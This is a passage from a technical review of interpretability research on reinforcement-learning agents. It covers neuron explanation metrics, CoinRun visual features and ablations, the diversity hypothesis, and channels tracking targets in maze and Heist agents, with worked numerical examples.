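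It also matters whether the neuron gives the same signal in both branches. Wang and colleagues identify 6B by an output of −0.914 or less, and their method assigns 6A a different range. If the ranges are reliable, the rest of the network can distinguish the branches from this neuron's output alone. The neuron would then be closer to a signal with several levels than to an on/off detector for "A or B".

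### The mutual information gap

To compare whole networks, Wang and colleagues asked how clearly each path belongs to one neuron. They treat every path in every neuron's tree as a yes-or-no fact about the state. The entropy H of such a fact is the uncertainty about whether it holds, which is 1 bit if it is true half the time. The mutual information I between a neuron's output and the fact is the amount of that uncertainty that the output removes. The mutual information gap is the lead of the most informative neuron over the runner-up, divided by the entropy and averaged over all K paths:

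gap = (1/K) Σₖ (1/H[Pₖ]) × ( I[z\*; Pₖ] − maxⱼ { I[zⱼ; Pₖ] − I[zⱼ; Pₖ; Qⱼ] } )

Here Pₖ is the k-th path, z\* is the output of the neuron most informative about it, and zⱼ is the output of any other neuron. Qⱼ is the path that neuron j is most informative about. The last term corrects for correlated paths. A neuron that responds to running fast will also be somewhat informative about "moving forward" because the two occur together, and that alone shouldn't make it count as a competing neuron.

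When Pₖ is true half the time, a best neuron that reveals 0.8 bits about it and a runner-up that reveals 0.5 have an uncorrected gap of 0.3. If the runner-up's own best path shares 0.4 bits with Pₖ, the correction reduces the runner-up's 0.5 bits to 0.1, and the gap rises to 0.7. Subtracting the shared information is an approximation, because the exact correction requires a probability distribution that is usually unavailable. The approximation never overstates the runner-up's remaining information, so the gap can be too large but not too small.

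The correction can also hide real duplication. In the HalfCheetah NCP, command neurons 0 and 1 each have a single cut on the same back foot angle, at −0.05 and −0.04 respectively, so they probably carry nearly the same information. But because neuron 1's best path is almost identical to neuron 0's, the correction removes nearly all the information neuron 1 provides, and the gap is calculated as if no other neuron duplicated neuron 0.

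The gap has a more basic limitation as a test for unrelated triggers, because it compares neurons on only one path at a time. Suppose a neuron's output has four levels, one for each combination of two independent facts. If no other neuron carries information about either fact, both facts have a gap of 1, the highest possible, even though the same neuron responds to both.

Modularity, another of their measures, comes closer to that question. For each neuron it takes the path about which the output reveals most, P\*, and penalizes information about all the others:

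modularity = 1 − Σ (I[z; Pₖ] − I[z; Pₖ; P\*])² / ((K − 1) × I[z; P\*]²)

The sum runs over every path except P\*, and the network's score is the average over its neurons. Dividing by K − 1 makes high scores easy to get. The HalfCheetah NCPs have about 39 paths in total, so a neuron that carried equal information about two unrelated paths and none about the rest would still score 1 − 1/38 = 0.974, compared with the reported average of 0.979.

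Modularity can also penalize a neuron for tracking a single reading. Suppose a neuron's output reveals exactly which of four equally common height bands the robot is in. The output gives 0.81 bits of information about each band, and the correction removes only 0.12 bits. Each of the other three bands then adds 72% of the penalty that a completely unrelated path would, even though all four are ranges of height.

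### What the comparison of networks found

The table compares NCPs with fully connected networks, in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Wang and colleagues trained five HalfCheetah networks of each type from different random seeds, and the figures after ± give the spread over seeds.

| | Fully connected | NCP |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information gap | 0.182 ± 0.013 | 0.216 ± 0.042 |
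| Modularity | 0.962 ± 0.008 | 0.979 ± 0.005 |
| Paths per neuron | 5.66 ± 0.46 | 3.94 ± 0.25 |
| Conditions per path | 2.54 ± 0.12 | 2.08 ± 0.02 |

The NCPs' trees are clearly smaller. Their lead in the gap is only 0.034, less than the spread among their own seeds. The lead also depends on the tree settings. On the pendulum, NCPs lead 0.365 to 0.301 when each leaf must hold at least 10% of the data, but fully connected networks lead 0.380 to 0.343 when the minimum is 20%.

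Wang and colleagues also tested whether a larger gap goes with shorter explanations, which earlier research had found easier for people to use. Across six types of network, the rank correlation (where 1 means identical rankings) between the gap and having fewer paths per neuron was 0.43 on the pendulum, 0.42 on HalfCheetah and 0.66 on a driving task. They conclude that the gap tracks explanation quality most consistently, although on HalfCheetah another of their measures, the variance of a neuron's output within each path, had a stronger correlation with fewer paths, at 0.51. The driving figure comes from only six networks, so chance alone could easily produce it. The gap and the number of paths also come from the same trees, so some agreement between them is expected.

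The trees describe one time step at a time, a limit that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An NCP's neurons retain traces of earlier inputs, so the trees leave out part of what determines the output. Yasui and colleagues make a similar criticism of explanations of walking and running in general. In their agent, one airborne phase leads to two different continuations about equally often, and the body's pitching speed matters much more before one than before the other. An analysis that pooled all time steps would probably miss this difference. They study the agent's movements, not its individual neurons, so their results don't test the trees directly, but one could fit a separate tree to a neuron for each phase.

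People also chose the readings that the trees use, and the networks are very small, with only four to ten neurons examined in each NCP. Wang and colleagues computed the same measures for 128 internal values of one larger model, a transformer trained to run HalfCheetah, and found a gap of 0.167 and a modularity of 0.981. That modularity is even less informative than those of the smaller networks because there are so many more paths.

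Wang and colleagues switched neurons off only in the driving task, where the network learned by imitating a controller rather than by reinforcement learning. They removed each of the eight command neurons in turn and measured how much of the route the car completed without a crash. They had suspected that three neurons were dispensable, two because they mostly followed the car's speed and one because its tree had no splits. The car still completed at least 97% of the route when any one of these three was removed, but only 3% to 29% when any one of the other five was. The trees were a good guide to which neurons that network could do without, but the test doesn't show whether a neuron whose tree has several leaves serves one purpose or several. Testing that would require switching off HalfCheetah's neuron 3 separately in branch 6A and in branch 6B, and comparing how the robot's movements change.

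## CoinRun: visual features that answer to more than one object

An agent that plays from images receives a grid of coloured pixels, not readings such as altitude or thigh angle. Researchers therefore have no ready list of statements from which to build formulas or trees. They have to look at what activates a unit and name the feature themselves.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, labeled the visual features of an agent that plays CoinRun. In this game the player runs and jumps across platforms, avoids enemies, buzzsaws and lava, and collects a coin at the far end. A program generates each level's layout at random. Several of the feature labels contain "or".

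### What the network sees

The agent receives one image of 64 by 64 pixels at a time, with the player always at the centre. It has no memory, so the game paints the player's velocity into the top left corner as two small squares. The left square is black when the player moves left at full speed and white when it moves right at full speed. The other square shows vertical velocity in the same way. Only the coin earns a reward, so the value function estimates the chance of finishing the level, discounted slightly for the time it takes. After about 2 billion time steps of training with PPO, the agent failed roughly one level in 200.

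The network has five convolutional layers, followed by two fully connected layers and ten outputs. The outputs are the value estimate and a score for each of nine actions. Each channel in a convolutional layer is a small filter that the network applies with the same weights at every position in the image. The channel's output is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position.

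Hilton and colleagues focused on the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, because they had much more trouble finding interpretable features in the other layers. Going by the filter sizes they list, each output in this layer depends on a 24-by-24-pixel patch, which is large enough for an object but not for a whole scene.

### From channels to labels

They did not label the 32 channels one at a time. They first grouped them with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which looks for combinations of channels that tend to be active together. They collected a few thousand frames and put the layer's outputs into a table A, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. NMF approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

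A ≈ W H

Each row of H is one such combination, called a direction, and W gives the amount of each direction at each place. Neither matrix may contain negative entries. Suppose three channels output (2, 1, 0) at one buzzsaw, (4, 2, 0) at another and (0, 0, 3) at a coin. The directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3) reproduce all three outputs exactly, with the first corresponding to buzzsaws and the second to coins.

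Hilton and colleagues extracted 16 directions. For each one they found the places where it was most active, cut out the patches of image there, and wrote a label by hand. Most labels name one thing, such as "Coin" or "Step". Four contain "or":

| Label | Possible link |
|---|---|
| Agent or enemy moving right | Both are moving characters |
| Velocity info or left edge of screen | Both are at the left of the image |
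| Buzzsaw obstacle or platform | None in the game: one kills the player, the other is safe to stand on |
| Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen? | Unclear, as the question mark in the label suggests |

The agent and a right-moving enemy probably look alike. They play very different roles in the game, but the agent is always at the centre of the image, so later layers can distinguish them by position.

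The feature with the velocity label may have a single trigger. The velocity squares lie at the left edge of the screen, and a filter that responds to that edge might respond more strongly where the squares add contrast. Changing only the shade of the squares would show whether velocity matters.

"Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" is the best candidate for a feature that really mixes unrelated objects, although these two may also look alike to the network. The network seems to identify objects from small patterns of colour. In one frame, its value estimate dropped from 94% to 85% because the agent, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. If a few pixels of the right colours are enough to activate the feature, part of a platform may contain them too.

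Feature visualization, which Olah and colleagues used to look for a resemblance between cats and cars, failed here beyond the first layer. Hilton and colleagues got only featureless clouds of colour, even after they shifted the image randomly between steps, penalised extreme colours and retrained the agent on more varied graphics. The claim that buzzsaws and platforms have nothing in common is therefore based on how the patches look to people.

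### A coin feature that also responds to speed

A direction labeled with only one object can also respond to something else, because the label is based on a handful of the strongest examples. Hilton and colleagues found a second trigger for a coin-detecting direction by showing, for each position on the screen, the frame in which the direction was most active at that position. Coins filled much of the right half of the resulting picture, but in the top left corner the direction responded strongly to a white velocity square, which means that the agent is running right at full speed.

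Convolution makes this kind of sharing less ambiguous, because a channel with two meanings may have only one at each position in its grid. The velocity squares appear only in the corner, and coins never appear in the left half of the image. Between these two triggers, then, activity in the corner always means speed and activity on the right always means a coin. The fully connected layers have separate weights for different positions, so they can use the two signals differently. A lander neuron outputs a single number, so its output alone has no positional information to show which trigger caused it.

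The feature might also respond to both the coin and the white square because both suggest that the agent will soon finish the level, which should raise the value estimate. This explanation would fail if activity in the corner lowered the estimate or left it unchanged.

### How much did the grouping remove?

All these labels describe combinations of channels, so some mixing remained after an attempt to find more meaningful directions. Hilton and colleagues report that their directions were close to "one-hot", meaning that each consisted mostly of a single channel. The attempt could therefore do little to remove any mixing within that channel.

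The method also returned only 16 directions for 32 channels, too few to give each feature its own direction under superposition. Sparse autoencoders, which became common later, are designed to avoid this limit.

The list shows duplication as well as mixing. Three of the 16 labels mention the left end of a platform, two the right end, and two a buzzsaw. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a CoinRun agent with memory, reports that most single neurons in the agent's hidden state were hard to interpret, while combinations looked more meaningful. This is some support for studying directions, though the draft gives no figures for either observation.

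Hilton and colleagues also applied NMF to attributions, which measure how much each channel at each position contributes to the value estimate. They used integrated gradients, a method that scales the layer's activations a up from zero in small steps and adds up the effect of each entry:

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here F is the part of the network from this layer to the value estimate, ∇F is the sensitivity of the estimate to each activation, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the estimate minus its value when the whole layer is set to zero. Directions found this way are more likely to represent things that affect the value estimate than things that only activate the layer.

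With four directions, the labels were "Buzzsaw obstacle", "Coin", "Enemy moving left" and "Agent or enemy moving right". The pairing of agent and enemy in the last label appeared under both methods, so it is less likely to be an accident of one factorisation.

### Blinding the agent to one feature

To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. If v is the feature's direction, the edit replaces the activations a at each position with

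a − (v·a / ‖v‖²) v

In the three-channel example, if the buzzsaw direction is v = (2, 1, 0) and a place has activations (4, 2, 5), the edit removes (4, 2, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 5). The buzzsaw signal disappears and the coin signal remains. Because the real directions were nearly single channels, the edit is roughly the same as setting one channel to zero.

They made one edit for buzzsaws and another for left-moving enemies, and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by the object it hit. In the last row the network is unedited, but the buzzsaws are invisible.

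| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mostly caused the failures expected from its label. This is stronger evidence than the lander and blackjack tests provide, because only the network changed. The buzzsaw edit is also a control for the other edit, because it shows that removing an important feature doesn't make the agent generally clumsy around enemies.

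The enemy edit had one side effect. Failures from right-moving enemies rose from 0.12% of levels (12) to 0.97% (97), far too large an increase to be chance. Hilton and colleagues describe the edits as having no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, and they note that enemies can change direction. An enemy might walk left while the agent should be avoiding it, then turn just before the collision. The edit added 538 failures involving enemies, and 85 of them involved enemies moving right. If turning is the whole explanation, about one in six of the enemies in these added failures must have turned in the short time available.

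Alternatively, the feature may respond partly to right-moving enemies. In the three-channel example, suppose a right-moving enemy produces (1, 0, 3). Removing v = (2, 1, 0) changes this to (0.2, −0.4, 3), which damages the enemy's signal because it shares a channel with v. Such spillover can reveal that a feature also responds to an object its label omits. One could separate the two explanations by measuring the feature's activity in frames whose only enemy is moving right, or by recounting the failures, excluding enemies that had recently turned.

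Even if the feature is shared between enemies moving left and, to some extent, right, it would not be polysemantic, because those enemies form an ordinary category. Its label would be too narrow. An effect on an unrelated object would be stronger evidence of polysemanticity. For instance, if removing the "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature made the agent both hit buzzsaws and miss its landings, the network would be using that direction for both objects. The two published edits don't test this, because they remove features whose labels each name a single object.

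Editing the network to blind it to buzzsaws caused only about 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the edit raised this to about 50% at most before other abilities suffered, so Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The mixed direction that responds to buzzsaws or platforms could be one of them. That would explain why further blinding did wider damage, though nobody has tested this idea.

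### The diversity hypothesis

Only one of the five convolutional layers gave clear labels. Hilton and colleagues suggested that this layer was interpretable because it detects objects, and CoinRun randomises how objects are arranged. The game has only a handful of low-level visual patterns, and the early layers seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour combinations. Its high-level rules never change, and the later layers seemed to combine objects in ways hard to decipher.

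From this they proposed the diversity hypothesis: interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data is varied enough at that level. They argued for "only if" on the grounds that a network trained on little variety can memorise the data, so it doesn't have to learn general features. They meant "if" loosely, because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

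To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on fixed sets of levels, with two training runs for each set size. Two researchers then judged eight features of each agent on whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The first four columns of numbers give the percentage of features judged interpretable.

| Training levels | Run 1, rater 1 | Run 1, rater 2 | Run 2, rater 1 | Run 2, rater 2 | Mean | New levels completed |
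|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5 | 8.75 | 15 | 3.75 | 20 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 11.25 | 10 | 15 | 21.25 | 14 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 56.25 | 53.75 | 72.5 | 68 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 91.25 | 70 | 96.25 | 77.5 | 84 | 99% |

Interpretability scores rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 levels in both runs and for both raters. From 100 to 1,000 levels, the agents' performance on new levels improved by 11 percentage points, but the mean interpretability score fell slightly. The raters also disagreed widely at times, giving the same agent scores of 52.5% and 8.75%.

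Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven", and they acknowledge several flaws in the ratings, which were subjective. The raters were not told how many levels each agent had been trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because agents trained on few levels had smoother value estimates. The raters also stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which biases the results towards the trend they saw.

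The scores don't measure polysemanticity either. With 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level and the features focused on irrelevant background objects, apparently because the agent had memorised how much time was left. A feature that responds to several unrelated bits of scenery would get a low score, but they might all mark the same stage of a memorised level. A person looking at the patches would be unlikely to guess that shared cause.

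### What later work adds

Later researchers have used CoinRun and similar games more often than they have tested the hypothesis. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five CoinRun agents that learn in different ways, each trained on ten levels, a tenth as many as in the smallest set in the 2020 experiment. Because the study varies the learning method and not the number of levels, it can't show the effect of more varied levels.

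*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. Filan trained networks on data from 9,925 episodes to predict CoinRun's reward from pairs of consecutive frames. On 16 transitions where the agent reached the coin, one network predicted an average reward of 9.7, close to the correct 10. When Filan edited the same images so that the agent jumped up to a coin above it, the prediction fell to 0.15. The same network predicted about 9.9 for a pair of identical frames of random noise.

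This fits the "only if" half of the hypothesis. The layouts vary, but the agent nearly always meets the coin in the same way, and the network did not learn a general feature for reaching it. The list of open problems *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* describes a related result by Langosco and colleagues. During training, the coin was always in the same position. When they moved it, the agent still went to the old position and otherwise played correctly. A feature labeled "Coin" therefore does not guarantee that the agent is pursuing the coin.

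Another of Filan's experiments counts against the "if" half. He generated images of six coloured dots at random positions and trained networks to predict the average distance between dots of the same colour. The distances varied widely, and the task depended on them directly. He then trained probes, simple models that predict a quantity from a layer's activations, to recover the individual distances. Even the best probe's error was almost half the error from always guessing the average. But the networks had not learned the task very well, so better-trained ones might represent distance more precisely.

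In *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025) asked whether agents represent situations with similar meanings in similar ways. Earlier studies of Atari games had found that similar frames form clusters in a network's feature space, but Atari scenes are fixed, so frames with the same meaning also tend to have nearly the same pixels. Zhang and colleagues used Procgen, a collection of games with generated levels that includes a version of CoinRun, because the same kind of situation can look quite different in these games. They added a module to the agent that compresses its features and sorts them into clusters during training, and they report that the clusters group situations by meaning.

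Their result makes it more plausible that agents trained on varied levels learn general categories. It doesn't test the diversity hypothesis, which would require comparing agents trained on different amounts of variety, and the module itself may promote clustering. Separate clusters also don't imply that each unit responds to only one situation. Suppose one unit fires when the agent is jumping a gap or approaching a coin, and another fires when it is approaching a coin or climbing a step. Jumping activates only the first unit, climbing activates only the second, and approaching a coin activates both, so the three situations form separate clusters even though each unit responds to two of them.

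## Maze agents that use the same channels for several targets

CoinRun has only one thing to collect. In a game with several, a network could use separate channels for each target or the same channels for all of them. In one maze agent that researchers have studied, eleven channels track a piece of cheese. In another, a single set of channels responds to three keys and a gem, each at a different strength. A logical formula such as "key or gem" would omit those differences in strength.

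### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mazes varied during training, but the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

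A layer about halfway through the network's 15 convolutional layers has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose positive activity marks where the cheese is. To test these channels, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' outputs with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing their outputs with those from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing.

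Replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze sometimes changed the agent's most likely action at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, this happened in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but the changes in the second case mean that they also carry a little other information.

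Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse with a much smaller edit. When they set one number in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 numbers unchanged, the mouse often walked to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this effect with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to a chosen square, so that distant squares don't score lower merely because the path has more steps. Over all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

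"Cheese" may not be quite the right label. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, which also examines a network from Langosco and colleagues, reports that channels point to the cheese when it is in the top-right block, but often point to the top right when the cheese is somewhere else. A formula fitted to such a channel might read "towards the cheese, or towards the top right". The two directions were nearly always the same in training, so training did little to make the network separate them. Both conditions in the formula would come from one thing the network learned, which is where the reward usually was.

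The game also has no target other than the cheese, so a channel that responded to any target would look the same as one that responded only to cheese.

### Three keys and a gem

Heist is a maze game with several targets. The agent has to collect up to three keys, in the order blue, green, red, to open the matching locks and then reach a gem. Researchers at the University of Cape Town trained an agent on Heist with PPO for about 800 million steps. Its network had five convolutional layers and was modelled on the one Hilton and colleagues used for CoinRun.

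Their first experiment used a T-shaped maze with a single target at the end of one arm. At every step the agent took, they gave the network four versions of the image that differed only in whether the target was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. They averaged each channel's output over all positions in the grid. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels were active for all four targets, and they found none reserved for a single target. Each target produced its own level of activity, and the four levels rose and fell together as the agent moved. The correlation over time between targets averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer.

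These correlations are weaker evidence of sharing than they look, because the walls and the agent's position are the same in every version of the image and can produce a high correlation on their own. Suppose a channel outputs 1, 3, 2 and 5 over four steps in a maze with no target, a blue key adds 0.5 at every step, and the other three targets add nothing. The channel responds to only one of the four targets, yet its outputs for any two targets have a correlation of exactly 1. The difference in output levels between targets is the more useful finding. A fifth version of the image, with the target removed, would show whether a given channel responds to all four targets or to one.

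The network seems to start with separate detectors. In the first layer, the researchers found five channels that each identified the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five for the red key and three for the gem. Later layers combine these signals, much as Olah and colleagues' dog neuron combines heads facing left and right. Probes trained on a whole layer to identify the current target were right 96.6% of the time in conv2a and 99.3% in conv3a. The evidence for the first layer is weaker, because a probe on that whole layer was right only 20% of the time, even though it could have used those same detectors. A channel that signals "blue key" in every state would also be right about every blue key, so the detectors' false alarms matter as much as their accuracy.

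### Adding one constant to a whole layer

If later layers use the level of activity to determine which target the agent pursues, changing the level should change the target. The Cape Town researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one target in each arm, so the agent could go straight to any of them. Without intervention, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of runs, as it had learned to do in mazes with locks. The researchers then added the same constant to every output of every channel in a layer.

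| Layer | Constant added | First target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |

These are the best results from a sweep over many constants, so they slightly overstate the effect, but a change from 93% blue to 94% green is too large to be chance. The agent still found its way through the maze, although at extreme values it more often collected nothing.

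Signal strength seems to matter less in the cheese maze. Mini and colleagues recorded how the presence of cheese changed the outputs of the layer they studied. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it a second time, which doubled the signal, didn't change the mouse's choices. The signal appears to work more like a marker that is either present or absent.

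The Cape Town researchers suggest that agents with several targets may organise their channels differently from agents with one. That may be right, but the cheese network also has three times as many convolutional layers as the network with several targets, and it learned from 100,000 mazes instead of an unlimited supply. Training the smaller network on the cheese maze would show how much of the difference comes from the number of targets.

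### Marks on the places still to visit

To find out why the level is related to the target, the researchers followed individual channels through whole episodes. The average output rose sharply each time the agent collected something. In one episode, channel 18 of conv4a started at an average of −12.6 and ended at −0.8. On the grid, its strongly negative values lay along the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected a key, the values around the key went from strongly negative to nearly zero.

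The proposed explanation is that the network uses negative activity to mark the places it still has to visit, and removes the marks as it completes each step. Early in an episode, much of the maze is marked, so the average activity is very low. Adding a positive constant makes the layer's activity resemble what it would be later in the episode, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next.

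The account explains the switch from blue to green but not the rest of the table. Larger positive constants should move the agent on to the red key and then the gem, while negative ones should keep it pursuing the blue key. The conv2a results roughly fit this, with the red key peaking at +0.30 and the gem at +0.40. In conv4a, however, the agent pursues the red key when the constant is negative, and the gem never gets above 3%. The researchers say they are unsure why, and suggest that very low values may "wrap around" to an unexpected target.

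In a more direct test using the cross-shaped maze, the researchers clamped the activity in three regions of the grid to zero, which removes any negative marks there. The agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the researchers moved the targets to different arms, the agent still avoided the clamped regions, whichever target was in them. Clamping 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior, and leaving out just one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

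This is good evidence that the channels affect where the agent goes, but weaker evidence that the negative values are responsible. Clamping a region to zero removes everything those channels carry about it, perhaps including the corridors, so the agent might avoid the region simply because it no longer appears to have a way through. A cleaner test would copy in the values that the same region has just after the agent has collected its key, which would remove only the mark and keep the corridors.

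The other reason is that the next step of the network may discard negative values. If that step is an ordinary ReLU, it turns both −12.6 and 0 into 0, so replacing one with the other cannot affect the agent. Any effect would then have to come from positive values in the same region, which the clamp also removes. Clamping only the negative values, and then only the positive ones, would show which of them cause the effect.

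If the account is right, the channels have one meaning, something like "there is still something to do over here". Other agents also seem to use channels as maps of what comes next. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban has channels that each stand for one direction. High activity at a spot means that the agent will push a box in that direction from there.

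It is less clear what the channel's level represents in Heist. In a full game the order of the targets never changes, so "the blue key is next" and "four things are left" are true at the same time, and the jumps during an episode could reflect either. The T-shaped maze favours the identity of the target, because it always contains exactly one item and the levels still differ, though a filter may respond more strongly to one colour than to another. Heist can also generate levels with fewer keys, which would separate the two explanations. When the blue key is next in a one-key level, only two things are left, so the channel's level should be the same as at the start of a three-key level if it tracks the target, and closer to zero if it tracks how much remains.

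### One threshold, several labels

A logical formula would describe a channel like this poorly, even if it scored perfectly. Suppose a channel's average output is 0 in an empty maze, 1 when the target is the gem, 2 for the red key, 3 for the green key and 4 for the blue key, and the sample contains 100 states of each kind. The best formula then depends on the activation threshold β.

| β | Best formula | J |
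|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Blue or green or red or gem | 1 |
| 1.5 | Blue or green or red | 1 |
| 2.5 | Blue or green | 1 |
| 3.5 | Blue | 1 |

The channel is the same in every row and every formula fits it perfectly, but the label ranges from "responds to any target" to "detects the blue key". A researcher who looked only at the strongest responses, as Mu and Andreas did with image classifiers, would get the last row. With the lower threshold, the formula looks like a list of four triggers. None of the four labels shows that a green key produces a 3 and a red key a 2, which is the information later layers would need to choose between the keys.

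One of the real channels, channel 18, has an average that stays below zero for the whole episode. If β were zero, as it is for the lander, this channel would never count as active and would get no formula.

### A description for each range of activity

One remedy is to describe each range of a neuron's output separately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) sorts a neuron's non-zero outputs into five clusters of similar values and searches for a formula for each cluster. The score is still J, but the neuron counts as active only when its output lies in the range of the cluster being described. With one range around each target's level, the method would give the invented channel four short labels, none containing "or".

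Running several searches per neuron is slow, so the program skips formulas that cannot score high enough, much as La Rosa and Gilpin's later search does. On average, it calculated exact scores for 129 formulas per neuron instead of 39,656.

They applied the method to image classifiers. In one of them, the formulas for neuron 455 describe streets in more and more specific settings as its output rises. The formulas for neuron 368 describe windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges of its output. They judged that about 85% of 128 randomly chosen neurons responded to unrelated things somewhere in their full range. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the strongest outputs, had found 31%.

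The share of neurons judged consistent depends heavily on how one treats their weak outputs. For 93% of neurons, the lowest output range got what La Rosa and colleagues call a default label, such as "black or blue or grey". The search returns such labels for untrained networks too, so they probably don't reflect what a neuron has learned. They also get the best scores, because colours cover so much of every image. The average J was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest. If every default label had counted as an unrelated meaning, at most about 7% of neurons could have been consistent across all ranges. The reported figure is about 15%, so at least some of these labels must have been disregarded in the inspection. La Rosa and colleagues describe the judgement as subjective and the percentages as only an indication.

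They also studied a layer with no ReLU, where outputs can be negative. Default labels made up 95% of the labels for outputs near zero, but only 5% at either end of the range. Strongly negative outputs were associated with specific concepts as often as strongly positive ones. This makes it more plausible that a maze agent, such as one trained on Heist, could use negative values to mark places, and it is a reason not to treat all negative values as "off".

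Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, start from the concept instead of the range. They collect a neuron's outputs on examples of a concept, such as news stories about sport, and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ. The concept's range is then

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

In the language models studied, a neuron's outputs for one concept roughly follow a bell curve, so this range covers nearly 99% of them. To test the ranges, the researchers tried to make a model unable to recognise one topic by setting the chosen neurons to zero, either always or only when a neuron's output fell within the topic's range.

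| Model, sorting news stories | Edit | Fall in accuracy on the erased topic | Fall on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Whole neuron | 87 points | 16 points |
| GPT-2 | Range only | 85 points | 6 points |
| Llama | Whole neuron | 93 points | 66 points |
| Llama | Range only | 94 points | 48 points |

Part of this advantage is built into the method. The range contains almost all of the neuron's outputs for the erased topic, so the two edits affect that topic almost equally. For other topics, the range edit can only change fewer outputs. The benefit depends on how far apart the neuron's outputs for different topics are. If two topics have bell curves of equal width, their ranges overlap unless the means are more than 5σ apart. With means 2σ apart, one topic's range still contains about 69% of the other's outputs. Such overlap would explain why Llama lost so much accuracy on topics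 other than the one being erased. Haider and colleagues found the most overlap in early layers and in the neurons that mattered least for a concept.

When the levels for different targets overlap, formulas fitted to a range also need an "or" again. Suppose that in the invented channel, half the states for each target are at that target's own level, a quarter are one level higher and a quarter are one level lower. The 100 states at level 3 would then consist of 50 with a green key, 25 with a red key and 25 with a blue key.

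| Formula for level 3 | Covered at level 3 | True or at level 3 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 50 | 150 | 1/3 |
| Green or blue | 75 | 225 | 1/3 |
| Green or blue or red | 100 | 300 | 1/3 |

The three formulas tie on J, so J is no reason to prefer the simple one. Before fitting formulas to a Heist channel, it would help to plot its outputs separately for each target, which is easy because the game tracks the next target. If the four curves are well separated, a description for each range is useful. If they mostly overlap, the level of a single channel doesn't identify the target, and the network must be combining many channels.

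### Does the autoencoder rule out polysemanticity?

The Cape Town researchers also considered whether superposition explained the shared channels. If it did, a sparse autoencoder should be able to find a separate feature for each target.

The researchers trained five autoencoders on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many entries as the layer has channels. When they replaced a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for conv4a and 102% for conv3a. But the entries looked much like the original channels. Their activation levels differed between stages of the game, and a single entry could steer the agent to several targets depending on how strongly the researchers activated it. The researchers concluded that the network really does use the same channels for several targets and that "this isn't polysemanticity".

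The trouble is that an autoencoder can also reach these figures by copying. For each channel with output c, it can set up two entries:

e₁ = max(0, c) and e₂ = max(0, −c)

Since e₁ − e₂ = c, the reconstruction is perfect. In a layer with 32 channels, the copy uses 64 of the 128 available entries, and at most 32 of them are active at once. Any sharing in the channels reappears in the entries, whether or not the network has separate underlying features.

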